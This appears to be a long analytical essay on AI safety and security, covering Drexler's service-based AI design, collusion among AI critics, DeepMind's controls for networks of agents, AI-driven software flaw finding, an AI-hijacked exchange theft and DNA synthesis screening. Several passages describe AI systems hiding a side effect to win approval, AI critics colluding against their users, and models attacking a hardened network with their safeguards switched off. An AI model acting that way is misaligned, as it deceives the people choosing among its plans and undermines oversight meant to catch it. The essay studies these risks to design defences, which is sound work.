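Nobody would then need a self-improving agent with broad goals to get better medicines or software, so the incentive to build one would be weak. Drexler still expects somebody to build one unless others prevent it, and the services would make building one easier. He hopes strong AI security services will exist by then. He also warns that criminals could use AI services, and that companies could sell services that please the people they harm.

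### Designing a vaccine with separate services

A health ministry that needs a vaccine against a new virus could give one powerful agent the goal of ending the epidemic. Drexler discusses a similar example, in which an agent must cure cancer and its instructions don't rule out kidnapping people for experiments.

With separate services, the ministry would ask several systems to propose designs. Other systems would look for faults. One might check whether a design resembles a human protein and could turn the immune system against the body, while another checks whether factories could make it. A testing service would run simulations and laboratory experiments on the designs that pass these checks. People would then decide which ones to try on volunteers. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes a general version, in which AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, people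 choose among the plans, and further systems carry out the chosen ones and monitor progress.

None of these services has the goal of ending the epidemic, so none has a reason to kidnap volunteers. Human approval needn't slow the work much, since the law already requires it for medical trials.

A service could still mislead the people who choose. Suppose a design would save 1,000 lives if the ministry adopted it, and the chance of adoption is 50%. If the ministry scores the system that proposed the design on expected lives saved, the score is 500. By hiding a side effect, the system might raise the chance of adoption to 90% and its score to 900. Drexler proposes scoring advice on how well it would work if people followed it. The score is then 1,000 whatever the chance of adoption, so the system gains nothing by being persuasive. He admits that competition between developers may still favour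 systems that tell customers what they want to hear.

The arrangement also relies heavily on good critics, and Mollick's experiment with Auden's course suggests that current models may be weak critics. Critics would probably do best where a laboratory test can show whether they are right.

### Would a single agent do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he expected unified agents to outcompete services eventually. He thought powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

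Many tasks are hard to divide among specialised services. To write his essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Vaccine research might have the same problem, because someone who struggles to manufacture one design may get an idea for a better one. Ngo accepts that a good AI system may have separate parts, but he doubts that parts whose roles people chose and understand can compete with whatever structure emerges from training.

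Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy, the company has no reason to keep paying one. The separate services may then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value.

Drexler's report responds to part of this. People may be too slow for missile defence and financial trading, but they usually have time to make strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options to choose from. Senior leaders also tend to hold on to their authority, though this argument is more convincing for presidents than for middle managers, whose employers can replace them. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that the merged company would be dangerous and considers this threat more relevant than others.

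The service that coordinates the rest is another weak point. In the vaccine project, it might decide which laboratory gets money and which results the ministry sees. It needs broad knowledge and has to plan over months, so it looks a lot like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. He could divide the coordinator into smaller services too, but that again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

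Since 2019, developers have mostly built general-purpose models instead of a separate model for every task, largely because of cost. In an invented example, training a narrow model from scratch costs $100 million per task, while a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task. Narrow models are cheaper for five tasks, at $500 million compared with just over $1 billion. For 100 tasks, they cost $10 billion, while the general model costs $1.1 billion.

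This counts against the idea of one model per task, but a general-purpose model can still do a narrow job. Drexler has since proposed building systems in which language models play diverse roles. The vaccine project's proposers and critics could then be copies of the same model with different instructions, and the ministry could give each copy only the data and tools it needs.

However, restricting what an AI is allowed to do is a weaker safeguard than limiting what it knows how to do. A program that only knows how to translate can't design a virus for anyone, but a general-purpose model used as a translator may know how, so safety depends on whether its restrictions hold.

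### Can the services conspire?

Another critic put Ngo's dilemma more starkly, arguing that either the divided services would lack real intelligence, or one of them would be so intelligent that it alone would pose the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence. Drexler replied that his argument doesn't require the parts to be weak, because even superintelligent systems could check each other as long as they couldn't successfully collude against their users. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column applies them to the vaccine project.

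| Easier | Harder | In the vaccine project |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ten critics review each design |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can report a fault directly to people |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and aims | Critics score points for faults that tests confirm |
| Free communication | Few channels | Critics can't message the proposers |
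| Repeated dealings, visible choices | Single decisions, little visibility | Critics keep no memory of earlier designs |
| Everyone knows the set-up | Little shared knowledge | Critics don't know who else is reviewing |

Suppose a proposer hides a dangerous side effect, and each of ten critics has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it. If the critics are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model and always react in the same way, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single critic.

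General-purpose models therefore make Drexler's defence harder to arrange. Different instructions and training can make copies of one model behave differently, but the copies may still share its blind spots. Using models from several companies would help, though only a few companies make the best ones.

A common objection is that systems much cleverer than their designers would find ways to cooperate that the designers hadn't thought of. This only partly undermines Drexler's claim, which is that collusion is avoidable under the right conditions. The objection is also weaker for competent AI than for superintelligence. But collusion doesn't always take great intelligence, as the pricing software at German petrol stations suggests.

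### When many limited agents add up

Drexler sees spreading general ability over many limited systems as a way to make AI safer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the same development as a possible danger. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable by itself.

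Their example is producing a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the results together. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because the best models are too expensive for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists.

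Part of the argument is already dated. When the paper was written, most models' time horizons on software tasks were below three hours, and the best models now reach up to 27 hours. If single models keep improving at that rate, one of them may become generally capable before any patchwork does. But Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for employees suggests that single models still have gaps that other agents or people could fill.

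A patchwork would be hard to notice. A company can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network of agents that different companies own. The network's abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems their members can't solve alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. LeCun's specialised defender might find no single machine to neutralise. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a follow-up on governing economies of AI agents, describes a related problem, that verifying each agent is safe doesn't show that the whole system is.

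The DeepMind researchers propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation from outside. The market rules are the most detailed. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and before taking on a risky task it would deposit money that it would lose if it behaved badly. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the databases it could search and the tools it could use. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that holds sensitive data. If activity became dangerously fast, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop it.

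Tomašev and colleagues think these rules could make many agents easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can observe messages and payments more easily than the reasoning inside a model. Their view here is close to Drexler's. Their layers of protection also have the weakness that critics see in his proposal, since together they give strong protection only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

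The proposal has drawbacks that its designers acknowledge. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every connection to it is also a way for harm to escape. People could approve each important action, but a capable network might overwhelm them with requests. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones, in the same race that the two AI companies faced earlier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

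Their paper proposes a design and doesn't report a trial. It also assumes that somebody will build the controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), the earlier paper the design builds on, describes the default as agents taking part in the existing human economy. In that economy, each company sets its own agents' permissions, and no common authority can halt all the agents.

By 2026, "specialised" often describes the role, tools and permissions given to a general-purpose model. That removes much of the advantage LeCun expected from specialisation, because the attacker and the defender may be running the same model. The defender therefore needs another advantage, such as earlier access to the software it protects.

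## Finding and fixing software flaws

Software companies have that kind of early access to their own programs, but finding a security flaw doesn't make anyone safer by itself. Someone has to tell the program's maintainers, the maintainers have to write a fix, and every organisation that runs the program has to install it. Until then, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it.

AI has sped up the search for software flaws far more than the later steps, such as fixing them, which still depend on people with limited time. The shortage of time is worst in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Banks and phone makers build on open-source programs, but the people who maintain these programs are often volunteers.

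### Finding a flaw

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test how well AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The entrants were specialised defensive systems of the kind LeCun expected to win, though they relied on general-purpose language models for part of the work.

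On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. About 50 organisations used it to search their own code. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and publishes a tally of possible flaws, which stood at 37,966 on 2 November.

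Many of these candidates may not be real flaws, because a model can mistake harmless code for a flaw. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). More than 31,000 were still waiting for review. Anthropic says the bottleneck is its human capacity to check findings.

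In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that sign up. Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the service sends maintainers reports with proposed repairs. Anthropic's staff don't have to check these reports before they go out, so the maintainers check them.

Early results from curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, show how much of maintainers' time that can take. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed 34 published reports. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet decided on nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they had decided on, compared with 94% of the findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers checked. If each report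 took two hours to judge, the maintainers spent 50 hours to learn of six minor flaws. The share confirmed may be higher for other projects, since people have searched curl for years and have probably found the easy flaws.

### Telling the maintainers

Someone who finds a flaw in another person's program usually reports it privately and promises to publish nothing for a fixed period. This gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, and the deadline discourages the maintainers from ignoring the report.

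Anthropic has allowed 90 days between reporting a software flaw and disclosing it publicly. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The longer period made sense when a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw within months, but if one model can find a flaw, it is now increasingly likely that someone running another model will find it too.

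Suppose outsiders have a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw. The chance that it stays private for three months is then about 97%. If better models raise the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance that the flaw stays private for three months falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance that it stays private for one month would still be 80%.

A shorter deadline helps only if the maintainers can meet it. If they can't, publication reveals the flaw to attackers who hadn't found it. Anthropic plans to agree longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure, and the new deadlines won't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. But the company admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, past its existing deadline, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

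### Writing the repair

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures that critics of Glasswing cite most. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source programs listed 217 as "fixed" and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4% of these 5,083 flaws have a repair. VulnCheck adds that the ledger grew by 11,813 findings and only 15 repairs between 8 September and 2 November.

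The true share of flaws repaired is probably higher than 4%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports another Anthropic tally, in which maintainers had repaired 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12%, though that still leaves about seven in eight unrepaired. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic, twice the number of repairs in the ledger, in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. It also notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, so repairs may take a while to show up.

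VulnCheck also holds duplicate findings against Glasswing, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in those eight weeks. It suspects that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If so, Anthropic's search added little in those cases, but the count of repairs understates how safe the programs are.

Large companies repair flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an "issue" could be anything from a dangerous flaw to a careless setting.

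The dispute over Glasswing largely leaves out these repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own software, Anthropic's ledger doesn't record the fixes. The 4% therefore describes the open-source part of the project, where staff are scarcest. It would be a poor estimate of Glasswing's overall results, and nobody outside the partner companies can make a better one.

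The systems in DARPA's contest repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, and Anthropic tries to send a proposed repair with each report. The main difficulty now is review, because a maintainer still has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether the repair breaks something that other programs depend on. Volunteers may have little time for this work, which a company could pay more engineers to do.

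### Installing it

A software fix protects only the machines that have it. Phones and web browsers may install one overnight without the owner noticing. A hospital may have to test a fix for a scanner before installing it, because a scanner that stops working can also harm patients. The hospital may also have to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to approve the fix.

Anthropic's new policy will shorten this stage as well. From January, the company will publish the full technical details 30 days after a repair becomes available, down from 45. An organisation that takes 40 days to install repairs would finish five days before publication under the old policy, but under the new one attackers could have the details for ten days while its machines are still unprotected.

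AI could help test and install fixes, but defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this argument in a post described in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company that lets an agent change its own network needs permission from the people who rely on that network and bears the consequences of every mistake.

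Years of underinvestment make this worse. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Using a better model to find new flaws doesn't help a council that still hasn't installed last year's patches.

### What attackers have done so far

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

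If the number of recorded flaws doubles while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited also doubles, for example from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI had only helped defenders find old flaws and repair them in time, the share should have fallen instead of holding steady. The share may also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in November.

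The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. A doubling from 700 to 1,400 exploited flaws could therefore mean much more than twice the damage, or less than twice.

Attackers have so far exploited two of the 442 flaws found by Anthropic in VulnCheck's count, or 0.45%. At the usual rate, they would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that reporting the flaws privately prevented attacks.

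In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI. The attackers combined cheap AI models with tools that security professionals had built to test networks.

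None of the weaknesses exploited in those attacks was new. The NCSC said the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't do before, but made attacks faster and cheaper and let attackers run more of them. That makes installing fixes slowly riskier. A company with an old, unrepaired flaw might once have escaped because no criminal had time to try it.

### A test on a well-defended network

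The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested whether models can also break into networks with sound basic security. It built a simulated network, Zero Energy, for a fictional company with valuable research. A security firm helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy was much better protected, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

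AISI told each model to take control of the research part of the network but not how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The successful attacks were cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original security research during the attacks, which models had not done on any earlier AISI test network.

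Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A good team might have caught one within 15 hours. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended.

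Other conditions made the test harder, or at least less like attacking an ordinary company. Zero Energy had none of the old machines and hurried employees common in real networks. AISI thinks a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. All 23 successes were against the same network with the same mistake in it, so they are good evidence that these models can reliably beat that network, but weaker evidence about how many real networks they could beat.

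Results were more mixed in a broader test, in which the security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI's rules reserve the rating "Critical" for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level, and AISI says its result supports the rating. The result matters most because criminals may soon be able to get models with similar abilities. They can't simply switch off OpenAI's safeguards, but freely downloadable models tend to catch up with the best ones, and their users can remove any safeguards.

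### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool used in the $6.3 billion Binance hack belonged to Binance itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. In his view, the lesson is about companies giving AI tools too much access and has little to do with AI making thieves more skilful.

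How much of the loss to blame on AI depends on whether the thieves would have succeeded without the tool. If they would certainly have found another way in, AI caused none of the loss. If they would have had a 60% chance of success, the tool accounts on average for the other 40%, or about $2.5 billion. Nobody knows what their chance would have been. A patient group with a government behind it would probably have had other options, so attributing the full $6.3 billion to AI is almost certainly too high.

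The case also shows why counts of "AI-enabled" attacks can mislead. An attack can get that label because the criminals used a model to write an email, because a model carried out the whole attack, or because the victim's own AI tool was the weak point. A government can learn very little from the combined total about which of these to worry about.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a precisely defined kind, which repairing flaws one by one never does. It uses mathematics to prove a statement about everything the program could do, and a second program, the proof checker, then confirms each step of the proof.

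Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, an expert verifies fewer than two lines of code per working day.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, which averages nearly 1.5 million per library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude first had to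 repair bugs it had found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

No person could read that much proof, but a proof checker can verify it automatically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People need to trust only the checker, a small program that experts have verified. This removes the bottleneck in Glasswing, where a person has to judge each report.

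The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. A proof can cover far more than such testing because it can account for all possible inputs at once. Even an input of only ten bytes, about the length of a word, can take 256¹⁰ forms, or roughly 1.2 million billion billion. A computer trying a million of them every second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

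Claude's proofs cover only part of what would make a library secure. In one typical result, Claude proved that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. Attackers often exploit these errors, so ruling them out is valuable. But the proof applies only to one kind of chip and to programs that do one thing at a time. It doesn't cover larger inputs, or real applications that use the library in ways the test programs don't.

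Software proved free of memory errors can still contain other mistakes. A login program, for example, could accept an empty password if nobody asked for a proof that it checks passwords correctly. Someone has to write down what the program should do before a model can prove that it does so, and that takes judgement about what users need. A proof about Binance's software also would not have helped if the software worked as specified and the thieves tricked an employee.

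### Who gains the most

Defenders are probably ahead of attackers where a well-staffed firm maintains old code and controls its own updates. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws and the best available model can find 150 of them. If the firm repairs those 150 first, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. A better model may later uncover some of the remaining 50, but a firm that gets early access to it, as Glasswing's partners did, can repair those first too. Microsoft's October repairs fit this pattern, though nobody knows how many flaws remain in Microsoft's software.

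The same program is in much more danger if volunteers maintain it. If they repair only 12% of the 150 flaws, the more generous of the two estimates for Glasswing, 132 remain for an attacker to find. Old open-source code still contains many flaws. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude recently found 493 security issues in 25 established projects. Some of these led to repairs in OpenSSH, which administrators worldwide use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH is more than 25 years old and its maintainers are known for taking security seriously, so less careful projects are unlikely to be more secure.

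New code keeps adding flaws. If a team repairs 15 a month but its new features add 20, it falls further behind however good it is at finding them. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to connect AI assistants to other systems. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of the others had not been fixed. Amazon Web Services, which has many engineers, was one of the affected companies, so having staff isn't enough if a firm rushes to release.

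New code could also become the safest code, because a firm can scan it, and increasingly prove properties of it, before anyone uses it or any attacker has a copy. These checks take time, and a firm that skips them can release sooner, so software makers are in much the same position as the two racing AI companies.

The evidence from these cases modestly favours attackers for now. Defenders have made more repairs than ever, but AI-assisted attacks are still rising, and they succeed against organisations that haven't installed available repairs. The balance could shift within a year or two if proofs become routine or if most machines receive updates automatically. Volunteer projects already have thousands of reports waiting, so paying people to check them and release repairs would help these projects more than further scanning.

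## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Software fixes are slow to reach the machines that need them, but protection against a new virus takes even longer, because people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine while the virus spreads. A ransomware gang has to keep working to reach more victims, whereas a single release of a contagious virus could start a pandemic because the virus copies itself. Biology is therefore one of the main catastrophic worries about AI short of superintelligence. One success by a small group could be enough, and an obedient model with expert knowledge might supply skills that the group lacks.

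Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. Those test results are weak evidence that the models would provide such help. Two studies from February 2026 measured this help directly and got very different results.

### How much AI helps beginners

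The first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems to solve at a computer. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Most of the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did a single programming task under one of these conditions. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had tried four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the beginners with AI beat them on three of those.

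The comparison with experts is rough, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work differs from solving problems on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four people with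 AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. This suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

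The studies probably differ because much of laboratory work is manual skill. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they may understate how much today's models help. Neither measured how much models help people with some laboratory training, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

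Even modest help from AI could matter a great deal, because a pandemic could kill so many people. Suppose 20 groups try to cause a pandemic over ten years, each with a 1% chance of success, and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 0.2 pandemics and 2 million deaths. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to 0.28 pandemics and 2.8 million deaths. These inputs are invented, and help with single tasks may not carry over to a whole attack.

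### Checking the order and the customer

An AI model can give advice, but it can't supply biological material. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which use machines to build the sequence a customer chooses. Almost all of it goes to useful work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. Wittmann and colleagues, at Microsoft and elsewhere, call DNA synthesis a "choke point" because a digital design has to go through it to become physical. A small number of suppliers can therefore stop many kinds of misuse.

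*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks on an order for synthetic DNA. First, software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want that sequence. Many customers do, because vaccine research often requires parts of the pathogen.

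LeCun's argument works best for specialised systems with well-defined tasks, such as screening software that recognises known sequences. The US standards institute, NIST, tested several tools without telling their developers which sequences were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern. False alarms also do much less harm here than they would with LeCun's AI police, because a DNA supplier only has to ask the customer some questions.

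The check also works whichever AI model an attacker has used. The DNA supplier can refuse the order even if the attacker used a downloaded model without safeguards.

### A gap in the software

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft noticed that AI could defeat this check. Protein-design programs can produce new versions of a harmful protein, and screening software often missed the DNA for them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, measured this weakness and helped to fix it. They used freely available design programs to generate variants of known harmful proteins, then had the developers of four screening tools test whether their software flagged them. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) gives the totals as 76,080 variants of 72 proteins, mostly toxins.

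Before the repair, the tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preliminary version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that looked most likely to work. Nobody knows how dangerous the other 3% would be, because the researchers never made the proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out.

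The researchers told government biosecurity experts and the suppliers' trade body about the problem, and worked with them on the repair before publishing. They also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper. Scientists who want it have to apply to an independent organisation for access. The repair went more smoothly than much of the repair work on open-source software, probably because only a few developers, rather than thousands of volunteers, had to update their tools.

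In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that repaired or upgraded tools largely held up in a harder test, but warned that the tools would fail if protein design improved enough. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that better screening will probably need AI too. If so, defenders will have to keep improving their tools as the design programs improve.

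The 3% of dangerous variants that screening misses matter less if suppliers report flagged orders to the authorities than if they only decline them. With reporting, someone who orders a dangerous variant has a 97% chance of coming to the authorities' attention at the first attempt. Without it, a person whose order is declined can try another company.

### Why one careless supplier matters

Suppose there are ten suppliers, and nine of them use software that catches 97% of dangerous orders. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance of being caught is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%. If the attacker knows which supplier doesn't screen, the chance is zero, however good the software at the other nine is.

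Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, sets out its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. At 80% coverage, one supplier in five still wouldn't be screening both, so security would depend heavily on that secrecy.

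Suppliers have a reason not to screen, because skipping the checks can let them charge less or deliver sooner. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that an international non-profit, IBBIS, gives away an open-source screening tool, but somebody still has to investigate the flagged orders, and customers may dislike the delay. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking customers, and names cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

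DNA suppliers are in much the same position as the two AI companies in their race. Every supplier might prefer that all of them screen, because a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt the whole industry, but each one saves money by leaving screening to its competitors. A law that applied to all of them would remove that advantage, which helps to explain why the leaders of several American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too.

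Companies that ask for regulation may also hope to shape it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists among the risks regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. For example, large suppliers could support paperwork requirements that small competitors can't afford. That would be a reason to keep the rules cheap to follow, but it wouldn't justify leaving screening voluntary.

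### The rules at the end of 2026

The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal funding and a 2025 order overturned that. For more than a year, suppliers didn't know what the government would require.

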